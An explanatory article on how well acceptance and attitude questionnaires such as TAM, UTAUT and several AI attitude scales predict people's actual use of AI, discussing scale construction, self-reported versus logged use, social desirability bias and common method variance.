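# How well surveys predict people's responses to AI

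## What acceptance and attitude surveys measure

In acceptance and attitude surveys, people rate statements about a technology, such as that it would help them at work, that it worries them or that they plan to use it. Information systems researchers developed the best-known ones from the 1980s onward to explain why some employees adopted new office software and others did not. Psychologists, companies, hospitals and governments now use similar surveys about artificial intelligence. They often treat the results as a forecast of who will use AI, how much they will use it, and which policies the public will support.

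In *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing*, researchers wanted to explain nurses' intention to use AI. They had Chinese nurses rate twenty statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then reversed the scores for the negative statements and added everything up, giving each nurse a total between 20 and 100. Suppose a hospital runs the same questionnaire a month before an AI tool arrives on its wards, and one nurse scores 68. The management would like to know how well that score predicts whether the nurse will open the tool in the first week, still use it in six months, and follow its advice when the advice is wrong.

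### How answers become a score

Each statement in such a questionnaire is called an item. Researchers use a set of items, called a scale, to measure a construct, which is a psychological quantity, such as a person's attitude, that nobody can observe directly and that they infer from the answers. They use several items because any single answer depends partly on accidents, such as an odd word, a slip of the finger or a bad mood, and averaging the answers removes some of that noise.

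In *Attitudes towards AI*, for example, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) wrote 24 statements about AI and cut them to twelve to form the ATTARI-12 scale. Four statements concern what people think of AI, four what they feel about it and four how they are inclined to behave towards it. Half of each group is favourable to AI and half unfavourable. The first sample, 490 Americans from Amazon's crowdwork site, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers subtract each answer to an unfavourable statement from six, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and then average the twelve numbers to get the person's attitude score. The mean in this sample was 3.66, slightly to the favourable side of neutral.

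A single score is justified only if the twelve items measure mostly one thing. Factor analysis tests this by checking whether one or a few unseen variables, called factors, could have produced the correlations among the answers. An item's loading is its correlation with a factor. In the American sample, loadings on the common factor ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. Squaring these gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for, about 23% on the weakest item and 77% on the strongest. A model with only one factor fitted the data poorly, but the fit became good when Stein and colleagues added a second factor for the unfavourably worded items. They kept the single score because the common factor accounted for 79% of the variance the items shared, and the second factor for 21%.

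The scale is also reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. When 150 German students answered twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.80, so the score reflects something fairly stable about a person. But reliability can't establish whether the score is related to what the person does.

### From reasoned action to UTAUT

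Most acceptance questionnaires derive from the theory of reasoned action, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out in 1975. In this theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude toward performing the behaviour and on the subjective norm, their belief about what people important to them think they should do. In 1989 Fred Davis adapted the theory to computer use at work in his technology acceptance model (TAM). The model centres on two beliefs about the system, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, and its final version no longer included attitude.

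By the end of the 1990s, researchers had many rival models of technology acceptance. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight of them, with 32 constructs in all, and merged them into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). In UTAUT, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence shape intention. Intention and facilitating conditions then shape use. The strength of these links varies with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary. For example, effort expectancy affected intention more among older women with little experience of the system.

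| Construct | Model | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the behaviour | Reasoned action | Feelings for or against performing it | "Using the system is a bad/good idea" |
| Subjective norm | Reasoned action | Belief that important people think one should do it | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system" |
| Perceived usefulness | TAM | Belief that the system would improve one's job performance | "Using the system would improve my job performance" |
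| Perceived ease of use | TAM | Belief that using it would take no effort | "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me" |
| Performance expectancy | UTAUT | Belief that the system brings gains at work | "Using the system increases my productivity" |
| Effort expectancy | UTAUT | Ease that one associates with use | "I would find the system easy to use" |
| Social influence | UTAUT | Belief that important others want one to use it | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system" |
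| Facilitating conditions | UTAUT | Belief that support and equipment are in place | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" |
| Behavioural intention | All three | A stated plan to use it | "I plan to use the system", within a set number of months |

Several rows nearly repeat one another, which was the reason for the merger. For example, Venkatesh and colleagues found that researchers measured extrinsic motivation, a construct in one of the older models, with the same six questions as perceived usefulness.

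The researchers tested the theory on 215 employees in four organisations, each of which was introducing a new system, such as an online meeting manager or an accounting platform. Employees filled in the questionnaire after their training, then again one month and three months after the system went live. The researchers measured use as time spent on the system, taken from its logs, and the software logged out idle users so that their idle time would not count. Few studies of AI attitudes are designed this well.

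### Scales for attitudes to AI

Acceptance models assume that people decide whether to use a system. Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, objects that people often don't make this decision about AI, because an employer or a government installs it and they have to live with it. The objection is only partly right about offices. Two of the four organisations that Venkatesh and colleagues studied made use compulsory, and intention to use the system was about as closely related to the time employees spent on it there as in the other two. The objection is stronger for people such as loan applicants whose bank scores applications with a model, because they have no decision to make about using the model but may well have an attitude towards it.

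Four scales come up often. The longest is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which the Chinese nurses answered. Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found that its items fall into two groups. Twelve positive items cover the personal and social usefulness of AI ("Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier"), and eight negative items cover concerns about it ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister"). Another scale, ATTARI-12, covers thoughts, feelings and behaviour in one score.

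The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has only five items. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* (Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two as measuring acceptance and three as measuring fear. Grassini thinks the scale's wording, such as "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", is too extreme to capture mixed opinions.

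In Grassini's AIAS-4, people rate four statements from 1 to 10: that AI will improve their life, that it will improve their work, that it is good for humanity, and that they will use it in future. Grassini removed a fifth item, on AI as a threat to humans, because it correlated weakly with the rest. This made the scale more consistent but left it with no question about danger. One of the four remaining items already measures intention to use AI, so a researcher who uses AIAS-4 to explain that intention is partly correlating intention with itself.

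Scale developers disagree about whether liking AI and fearing it are opposite ends of a single dimension. Stein and colleagues think they are, but Schepman and Rodway keep two scores because a person can see AI's benefits and dread its consequences at the same time. The nurses' answers support keeping two scores. Alpha was 0.95 for the positive items and 0.96 for the negative ones, but 0.90 for all twenty together, although adding items on the same subject normally raises it. If all the items vary about equally, these figures imply a correlation of roughly zero between the positive and negative halves. The same calculation gives a similar result for the figures in *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*, a study that used a fifteen-item Chinese version. Some of this may come from respondents who agree with whatever they read, but either way the total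 score combines two nearly unrelated numbers.

The hospital's nurse with 68 points could therefore have answered in either of two quite different ways. Strongly agreeing with every statement, positive and negative, gives 60 points plus 8. Being neutral on every positive statement and mildly disagreeing with every negative one gives 36 plus 32. *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* reports the positive and negative scores separately, as the scale's developers recommend.

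### One label, many contents

Many others exist besides these four. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, searched the Web of Science, an index of academic journals, in June 2026 and found 298 studies since 2022 that developed, translated or tested a psychological scale about AI. Attitude was the most common subject, with 51 studies. Of these, 42 appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and 27 presented a new scale. The scales had four to 44 items and one to six dimensions (separately scored components). Two dimensions were the most common, in 22 studies.

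The counts in Olpak's review are, if anything, too low. Olpak included only English-language articles with "scale" or "instrument" in the title, which excluded the paper that introduced ATTARI-12. Olpak also mapped the scales without assessing their quality, so the review doesn't show which one is best.

Scales that measure attitudes toward AI can have the same number of dimensions but measure different things. Among the three-dimension scales Olpak describes, one for students separates thoughts, feelings and behaviour, one for engineers covers avoiding harm, transparency and privacy, and one for psychotherapy covers risks, technical advantages and personal advantages. A six-dimension workplace scale includes job insecurity and how human the AI seems. Each team has decided for itself whether worry about one's job is part of an attitude or one of its causes.

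If one survey reports favourable attitudes among doctors and another reports unfavourable attitudes among teachers, the difference may come from the professions or from the questionnaires. Converting both results to a range from 0 to 100 would not make them comparable, because the questionnaires use different items. Abbreviations can add to the confusion, since AIAS also stands for the AI Anxiety Scale, on which a high score means more anxiety. When the groups live in different countries, translation makes comparison harder still.

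What the attitude is about also matters. Nagel and colleagues gave 205 German-speaking adults both ATAI and a new scale about AI in psychotherapy. Scores on the new scale correlated at 0.45 with general acceptance of AI and at −0.38 with fear of it. Acceptance therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores on the new scale and fear for about 14%, so most of the differences in how people felt about an AI therapist had little to do with how they felt about AI in general. The theory of reasoned action allows for this by defining attitude as a feeling about a specific act, such as using a particular system in a particular job. General AI scales are less specific because they cover every kind of AI at once.

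### Explaining and predicting

Researchers usually report how well a model fits the data as explained variance, or R², which compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. An R² of 0.70 means that the model's total squared error is 70% smaller. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation.

UTAUT is famous for explaining about 70% of the variance (R²) in people's intention to use a system (69% in the first four organisations and 70% in two more). Intention was measured by three items on the same questionnaire as the predictors. The analysis pooled three rounds of the survey, so that 215 employees became 645 observations, and added more than thirty terms for combinations of age, gender, experience and other variables. In any single round, without those terms, the model explained 35 to 38%. For time logged on the system, the pooled version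 explained 47% and 48%, and the simple version again explained 35 to 38%. All these figures are adjusted for the number of predictors.

These figures all describe fit, which is a model's accuracy on the data used to set its weights. Software chooses the weights that make the errors in those data as small as possible, so some of the accuracy comes from chance patterns that will not recur. The hospital needs accuracy on new people. To measure that, a researcher sets the weights using one group, applies them unchanged to another and counts the errors. Venkatesh and colleagues surveyed 133 employees in two further organisations, but they estimated new weights from those data. The similar R² is good evidence that the same constructs matter in other offices, but it does not measure how far off a forecast based on the first six organisations would be in a seventh.

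To test accuracy at a later date, researchers also have to give the questionnaire before the behaviour occurs and take the weights from an earlier period, because people and products change in between. Venkatesh and colleagues met the first condition by comparing the intentions employees stated after training with their use of the technology in the following weeks. Studies that collect attitude and intention in one sitting meet neither condition.

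*Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) reports "predictive validity" for a ten-item GAAIS, based on its correlation with another questionnaire, the Technology Readiness Index. This is a normal use of the term among psychometricians, but a manager would be wrong to read it as evidence that the scale forecasts behaviour.

### What a correlation buys

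A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into correct guesses. Suppose that attitude and later use both follow a bell curve and are jointly normal, which roughly means that the cloud of points on a graph of one against the other is an ellipse. Split both at the median, and predict that everyone in the more favourable half will be in the heavier-using half. The share of correct predictions is

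1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Guessing gets 50%.

| Correlation r | R² | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

At r = 0.3, the hospital would classify six in ten nurses correctly, one more than by tossing a coin. At 0.6, about the strength of the link between intention and logged use in the UTAUT study, it would classify seven correctly. These figures are approximate because usage logs tend to be lopsided, with a few heavy users and many light ones. They also apply only when the nurses are split into two equal groups. If only one nurse in ten ever adopts the tool, a forecast that nobody will adopt it is right for 90% of nurses but identifies none of the adopters.

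Surveys predict the average behaviour of groups better than the behaviour of individuals. Under the same assumptions, the half of the staff with more favourable attitudes would exceed the other half in average use by about half a standard deviation at r = 0.3, and by nearly a whole one at r = 0.6. A hospital could use that difference to decide which wards should try the tool first, but it would have much less basis for telling a particular nurse that a score of 68 makes them a likely non-user.

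### Which response

Each correlation between a survey and behaviour concerns one behaviour, but "response to AI" covers several. First trial is whether a person ever opens the tool, and frequency is how often or how long they use it afterwards. When an employer makes a tool compulsory, nearly everyone tries it, so there is little variation in trial to predict, though the time people spend using it can still vary a good deal. Purchase also depends on price and income, and the person who buys a tool for a hospital ward is rarely the person who uses it. Political action, such as voting for a candidate who wants to restrict AI or joining a campaign against a data centre, can conflict with use. For example, a nurse may rely on the tool every day and still want the law to limit it.

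Reliance on advice is the hardest of these to measure. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that the researchers attributed to an AI or to humans, and half of the guidance was wrong. In the AI group, people's answers matched the guidance on 30.5 of 40 faces when it was right and 17.9 of 40 when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it helped. But a comparison group in earlier research had classified 67% of faces correctly, and people with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would still match it on about 27 faces when it was right and 13 when it was wrong. Compared with that baseline, the AI guidance changed people's answers on about four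 faces when it was right and about five when it was wrong.

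## Reported use and recorded use

Researchers can test whether a questionnaire predicts behaviour only if they also measure the behaviour. Most studies of AI acceptance measure it by asking the respondents, so they predict reported use, which is use as people describe it in a survey. Recorded use is use that researchers observe directly or find in logs or donated chat histories.

Reports differ from records because people forget what they did, conceal it, or classify it differently from the researcher. Suppose the hospital asks its nurse with 68 points about the past month. The nurse may forget consulting the tool for a few seconds between patients, or may remember but not report it because colleagues look down on using the tool. The nurse may also sincerely say that the tool never made a decision for them, even though the log contains the question "Which patient should I see first?" Asking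 about a shorter period helps with forgetting, and anonymity helps with concealment, but neither helps when the nurse and the researcher mean different things by "decision".

### How well people remember

The largest body of evidence predates ChatGPT. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both asked people about their digital media use and logged it. Across 66 comparisons, nearly all of them about phones or social media, reported and logged use correlated at 0.38. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a researcher who used people's own reports to split them into a heavier-using half and a lighter-using half would place about 62% of them correctly.

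Average amounts were no more accurate. The mean report came within 5% of the logged mean in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers cannot fix the problem by scaling every report up or down. Reports can also correlate strongly with logs and still have an inaccurate average. In one study of 45 people, the correlation was 0.87, yet people reported 73 minutes on average and the logs showed four. Those reports would rank people well but would not help anyone decide how many software licences to buy.

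People have the most trouble recalling things they do often, briefly and in the middle of something else, because they have no separate memories to count and have to estimate. Much chatbot use is like this. Random errors in these estimates would mostly weaken correlations with use. But Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used the medium, and one in which it depended on their well-being. Errors of this kind can create or hide relationships.

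This leaves a lot of room for error when a study has only reported use. Suppose an attitude score correlates with reported use at *a*, and reported use correlates with recorded use at *b*. The correlation between the attitude score and recorded use can then lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.38, the correlation between attitude and recorded use could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.99. It is 0.19 if attitude doesn't help predict recorded use once reported use is known. The 0.5 correlation between attitude and reported use may be too high, since answers within one questionnaire tend to agree for reasons unrelated to use.

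*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 donated chat histories. The amount of use was similar. Respondents reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained (95% confidence interval 0 to 4), but sessions per day and minutes per session were about the same. The kind of use differed much more. Typical prompts of a short paragraph were 54 percentage points more common in the survey, and typical prompts of one short sentence were 42 points more common in the histories. The median respondent named two types of task, but the median history contained four. Coding and translation accounted for much of that difference.

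Voncken thinks people remember long, carefully written prompts and forget the quick ones. This is plausible, but the thesis can't show it. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link survey answers to histories, so the groups may contain different people who used ChatGPT differently. Those willing to upload a history may well be more technical. The software that sorted prompts by type of task was also only moderately accurate, scoring 0.63 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. False labels would make a history look more varied than it was. Similar average amounts also don't show that individuals reported accurately, because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

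### Asking for an answer or for help

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, did link each person's account to the same person's history. They studied subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, and separated requests for an answer from requests for help in finding one. "What should my fitness goals be?" is a request for an answer, while "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" is a request for help. They called the first kind using AI as an oracle. Their scheme has eight roles for AI, in four pairs:

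| Task | AI gives the answer | AI helps the person find it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Explains why someone acts as they do | Suggests several possible explanations |
| Judging | Judges whether something is right | Provides considerations for a judgment |
| Choosing | Decides what to do | Sets out options |
| Expressing oneself | Writes the text | Edits the person's own text |

The 52 participants, all Americans from the research platform Prolific, reported which of eight roles they had given AI in the past six months and ranked those roles by frequency. They then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned about 30,600 of these messages to one of the eight roles and the rest to none.

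People under-reported asking for answers. When an answer-giving role was among a person's actual top three, their self-report put it in the bottom three or left it out in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for helping roles. People also overstated how much they asked for help. Of the helping roles they placed in their top three, 40% were actually in their bottom three, compared with 12% of the answer-giving roles. Deciding what to do was the most common role in the histories but came third in the self-reports. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent role, while picking one of the eight roles at random would have produced six or seven correct answers.

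The mismatch in time periods does not explain the gap. When Cheng and colleagues counted only messages from the past six months, the figures were again 49% and 19%. Without the writing and editing roles, the gap was wider, at 58% and 22%.

The sample is a bigger concern. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 of those finished. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations with an AI. The 52 were probably more comfortable than most people with showing researchers their private conversations, and the result provides little evidence about people who seldom ask AI anything personal.

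The results also depend on how accurately Gemini labelled the messages. Two human annotators each classified 219 of the messages used to check it, drawn from several datasets, and agreed with Gemini on 72% and 74% of them. They agreed with each other about as often, so some of the disagreement comes from the categories. But Gemini was much less accurate for some roles than for others. Of 30 messages that Gemini labelled as requests to explain a person's behaviour, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. If Gemini assigns this role too often, the role will wrongly appear in some people's "actual" top three, and an accurate self-report will look like under-reporting. The broader division was more reliable. Each annotator agreed with Gemini on 94 of 120 messages that it classed as requests for answers.

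The questionnaire's wording may also explain part of the gap. Participants ranked help with judgments second among the roles, but it came second to last in the histories. The questionnaire described this role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment." Someone who looked up a drug's side effects before deciding whether to take it could reasonably have ticked that statement, but Gemini's instructions for classifying the histories excluded factual questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the roles differently from how the classifier applied them.

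After seeing their results, 92% of participants agreed that the report was accurate, and about two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Their agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because they were reacting to Gemini's labels and a few example prompts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future work have people label a sample of their own messages, which would be a better test. People probably do ask AI for decisions more than they realise, but the 49% could easily change with a better classifier or clearer questions.

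### Fear of disapproval

In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The students and their peers come from the same population, so accurate answers to both questions should roughly match. The researchers attribute the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work.

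The gap could also arise if students overestimate how much others use AI, for example because they notice the classmates who talk about it. Measuring how much of the 30-point gap is concealment would require logs for the same students. In a follow-up survey, most undergraduates attributed the gap to shame and worries about seeming incompetent. Their answers are good evidence that students feel stigma, but they don't show how many students gave false answers about their own use.

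In other settings the bias could run the opposite way. An interviewer for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that employees might over-report AI use where employers encourage it, and Imas agreed that the context matters. A company that surveys staff about AI shortly after paying for it should therefore allow for over-reporting.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tested whether more people admit to using AI when their answers are more anonymous. They asked about 500 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. About 2,000 others took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. Only some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference in average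 counts estimates the share of people who had used it without revealing anyone's individual answer. The estimate was 14.2%, and the difference from 11.3% was not statistically significant.

But the researchers also examined donated ChatGPT histories from 408 other workers and found that 68.4% had used it on a study at least once. These workers all used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the surveyed group. That difference alone can't explain the higher figure, because even if everyone who admitted using AI was a weekly user, they would make up only about 18% of the weekly users in the survey. The donors had also made more than 1,700 submissions each on average, so they had many chances to use AI, and AI help appeared in only 1% of these submissions. Many workers may have forgotten a few occasions or not thought of them as AI help. A list experiment corrects for neither problem, since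 these workers would give the same answer however anonymous the question was. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025) warns that such methods can also add errors by confusing respondents or making a topic seem more sensitive.

Fear of disapproval can also change how people use AI, not just what they report. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants followed AI recommendations less often because they worried about how they would look, and they gave fewer correct answers as a result. So a nurse who reports avoiding an AI tool in front of colleagues may be describing their behaviour accurately.

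### What logs miss

Logs have errors too. Parry and colleagues list gaps in coverage, background activity that software counts as active use, and people who behave differently because they know they are being recorded. They still think logs are less biased than memory and recommend them in almost all cases. That advice works best when one log covers the whole behaviour, as it did for the office systems that Venkatesh and colleagues studied.

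AI use is more scattered. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% of donors used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. A chat history also leaves out a person's other accounts and the AI built into search engines, word processors and phones. *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (Hu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying students through their network traffic, partly because surveys miss habitual use. This could capture several services at once, but only on the networks that researchers monitor.

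Even a complete log may not show why someone used AI or what they did with the response. A request to summarise an article could come from a student avoiding the reading or from one checking their own summary, and a request for advice doesn't show whether the person followed it. Researchers still have to ask people about these things. Voncken suggests asking which tasks they have done at least five times in the last 30 days, because a question about what they "usually" do brings to mind only a few memorable tasks.

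Without asking anyone, the hospital could count how often each nurse opens its tool. But a nurse who never opens it and asks ChatGPT the same questions on their own phone would appear in the tool's log as a non-user of AI, and the hospital would probably find out only if the nurse chose to tell it.

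## Why answers within one questionnaire agree

Researchers who use acceptance models often point to how well the models fit. Critics reply with an argument in four steps:

1. Acceptance models fit survey data well.
2. Most of this fit is between answers that the same people gave in the same questionnaire.
3. Such answers agree partly because of how researchers asked the questions, and not only because of what people think and do.
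4. A good fit therefore overstates how much researchers know about behaviour.

Nobody seriously disputes that the models fit. Even the simple version of UTAUT explained more than a third of the variance in intention. But most of the evidence comes from single questionnaires. In *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009) analysed 75 data sets from studies up to 2004 that reported a correlation between perceived usefulness and use. No more than 12 of these took use from system records, and only three measured usefulness and use at separate times. They also had to exclude studies that measured usefulness and intention but not use. The logs that Venkatesh and colleagues collected were therefore unusual.

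It is harder to tell how much the way questions are asked increases the agreement between answers. If the increase is small, the critics' conclusion is true but unimportant.

### How a shared method creates a correlation

Common method variance is agreement between two measures that arises because researchers collected both in the same way. When one person answers both sets of questions, that person's habits, such as agreeing with most statements, affect both scores. People may also tick similar boxes when every question has the same response options. A general impression can influence answers to abstract statements more than answers to a question about hours. When people answer everything in one sitting, a passing mood can affect all their answers.

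Suppose that 60% of the variance in each of two scores comes from the construct it is supposed to measure, 20% from an answering habit that affects both scores equally, and 20% from random noise. If these parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between the scores is

r = 0.6ρ + 0.2

where ρ is the correlation between the constructs themselves. Two unrelated constructs would then appear to correlate at 0.2. A true correlation of 0.3 would come out as 0.38. But a true correlation of 0.5 would come out as exactly 0.5, because the noise lowers it by as much as the habit raises it, and one of 0.8 would come out as only 0.68. So it's wrong to assume that every correlation in a questionnaire is too high. The weak ones are most at risk, and the link between what people think of a technology and how much they use it may well be weak.

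Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how large the habit's share is. One way to find out is to measure several constructs, each by several methods, and check whether scores agree more when they share a method. Paul Spector did this in 1987 with ten published data sets and concluded that the problem "may in fact be mythical". As Sharma and colleagues recount, another team reanalysed the same data two years later and found a substantial effect. That team argued that some methods Spector had treated as different were quite similar. For example, ratings from 1 to 5 and ratings from 1 to 7 share nearly everything that could cause a bias.

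### Four ways of measuring use

Few studies of technology acceptance use several methods. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared studies with one another. All 75 data sets measured perceived usefulness in much the same way, by having people rate statements, but they measured use in different ways. The researchers sorted the measures of use into four types and ranked them by how closely they resembled the usefulness scale. To check the sorting, three people independently classified the questions from 28 studies, and they agreed almost completely. The researchers predicted that the more a measure of use resembled the usefulness scale, the more strongly it would correlate with usefulness. It did:

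| How the study measured use | Example | Mean correlation with usefulness | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| System records | Logged time on the computer | 0.16 | 3% |
| A number from the respondent | "How many hours did you spend last week on this system?" | 0.29 | 8% |
| A frequency scale | "How often do you use this system?", from "not at all" to "very often" | 0.42 | 18% |
| An agree–disagree scale | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 | 35% |

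A few studies had combined numbers with frequency scales, and their mean correlation, 0.38, fell between those of the two types.

How the studies measured use accounted for 56% of the variation between them in the correlation between usefulness and use. Whether the respondents were students and which usefulness scale they answered together accounted for another 7%.

The 56% is the share of the differences between studies that is associated with the type of measure, not the share of each correlation that is spurious. It depends on which studies exist. If all 75 had used agree–disagree items, the type of measure would have explained none of the differences, although every correlation would have had the largest possible bias. The table gives a better idea of the size of the problem, because it shows that a researcher who replaces logs with agree–disagree items can expect a correlation more than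 three times as high.

Some of that increase may have other causes. The studies weren't assigned to methods at random, so those with logs may have involved different systems and kinds of workers. The measures also capture somewhat different things. A nurse who opens a tool for two minutes every morning can truthfully agree that she uses it regularly, but a log of minutes would put her near the bottom. Noise in a measure of use also weakens its correlation with everything else. Sharma and colleagues could not correct for this because only 26 of the data sets included the reliability of the measure of use. When they repeated the analysis without the log studies, the remaining types stayed in the same order, so the pattern doesn't depend on those studies.

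An earlier study, *Measuring System Usage* (Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo, 1995), avoids the problem of comparing different workplaces. It compared self-reported use with computer-recorded use and related both to the beliefs in a modified TAM. The two measures were not strongly related, and the beliefs had distinctly weaker links to recorded use than to reported use. Straub and colleagues wrote that it was tempting to dismiss research confirming TAM as an artefact, but that other explanations would leave the model intact. Logs may miss some of the use that people remember. A possibility less favourable to TAM is that people who think well of a system overestimate how much they use it. That would make perceived usefulness correlate with reported use even if it were unrelated to real use.

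Sharma and colleagues estimated that, after removing the effect of method and adjusting for differences between the studies, the correlation was 0.01. One might hesitate to rely on a figure this low, and they note that it needs further correction for measurement error.

It is well below the 0.16 from the log studies, which were already the least exposed to the bias, so it depends heavily on the adjustment.

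Even a correlation of 0.16 between usefulness and logged use is weaker evidence against TAM than it looks, because in the model usefulness affects use through intention. If usefulness correlated at 0.5 with intention, and intention at 0.6 with logged use, the model would predict a correlation of only 0.3 between usefulness and logged use. The log studies found weaker correlations than that, but 0.59 was far too high to expect.

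### A milder estimate

In *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006) had reached a more reassuring conclusion after surveying 227 people and reanalysing 216 correlations from published information systems studies. They found common method variance but estimated that it raised correlations by about 0.10 or less. Most of the significant correlations stayed significant after they removed it.

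They used a marker variable, which is a scale that should have nothing to do with at least one of the others in the questionnaire. If it correlates with that scale anyway, the correlation presumably comes from the shared method, and researchers can subtract it from the rest. With an observed correlation r and a marker correlation m, the adjusted correlation is

(r − m) / (1 − m)

An observed correlation of 0.40 and a marker correlation of 0.10 give 0.33.

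An inflation of 0.10 can still matter, because lowering a correlation from 0.35 to 0.25 cuts R² by about half, from 12% to 6%. Both correlations would be statistically significant in a large sample, so significance is a poor guide to whether a result would help forecast behaviour.

The method also depends on a good marker, and most published studies did not include one. Researchers who reanalyse them often use the smallest positive correlation in the study instead. Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2010), in *A Critique of the Marker Variable Technique*, object that the technique's inventors also allowed other choices, such as the second-smallest correlation or the smallest one that involves the outcome, without saying which was right. The choice matters because a marker correlation of 0.05 lowers an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.37, while one of 0.20 lowers it to 0.25. Sharma and colleagues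 applied six selection rules to most of their own data sets and to the 19 studies that Malhotra and colleagues had reanalysed, and the rules led to substantially different conclusions. Malhotra and colleagues had themselves stressed that the technique needed further validation.

But a different choice of marker probably can't reconcile the two estimates. The marker correlation would have to be 0.51 to bring the average for agree–disagree items down from 0.59 to the 0.16 found with logs. It is hard to believe that unrelated scales would correlate that strongly merely because they were in the same questionnaire.

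A more plausible explanation is that the two teams measured different things. The marker formula assumes that the shared method raises every correlation equally, as a habit of agreeing with everything might. It misses a bias that affects only certain pairs of questions. For example, an employee who has just called a system useful may infer that they must use it regularly, but would infer nothing about an unrelated marker. So 0.10 may be about right for the effect of general answering habits but much too low for the bias in the correlation between usefulness and reported use.

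### Rebuilding TAM from newspapers

People may also answer two questions alike because the questions mean nearly the same thing. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested how much of TAM they could reproduce from the wording of its questions alone.

They used latent semantic analysis, which estimates how close words are in meaning from the contexts they appear in. It starts with a large table of how often each word appears in each article. Software then compresses the table so that each word has a short list of numbers, in this case 500. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never appear in the same article. Adding the lists for the words in a questionnaire item gives a list for the whole item, and the correlation between two items' lists shows how close the items are in meaning.

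Gefen and Larsen did this once with about 85,000 articles from the business press and again with about 163,000 from general newspapers, all from 1998 to 2007. The articles were not about technology acceptance. Another project had collected them because they mentioned the chief executives of large companies.

The researchers took the 15 items for usefulness, ease of use and intention from Davis's work on TAM. After they dropped four items that fitted more than one group, factor analysis sorted the other eleven into the three expected constructs. They then treated the 500 numbers for each item as answers from 500 people, although nobody had answered a question. Usefulness and ease of use "explained" 53% of the variance in intention with either set of articles.

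A second test gave a less dramatic result. It used items from an earlier survey about buying books and CDs online, for which the correlations between real people's answers were available. The first three rows below show the strength of each link in the model, and the last two show explained variance:

| | Real answers | Business press | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
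| Usefulness to intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Variance explained in usefulness | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| Variance explained in intention | 67% | 2% | 0% |

The articles reproduced the link between ease of use and usefulness almost perfectly, but not the links to intention. How much of TAM follows from its wording therefore depends heavily on the items. In this survey, at least, the researchers could not have fully worked out the respondents' intentions from the language.

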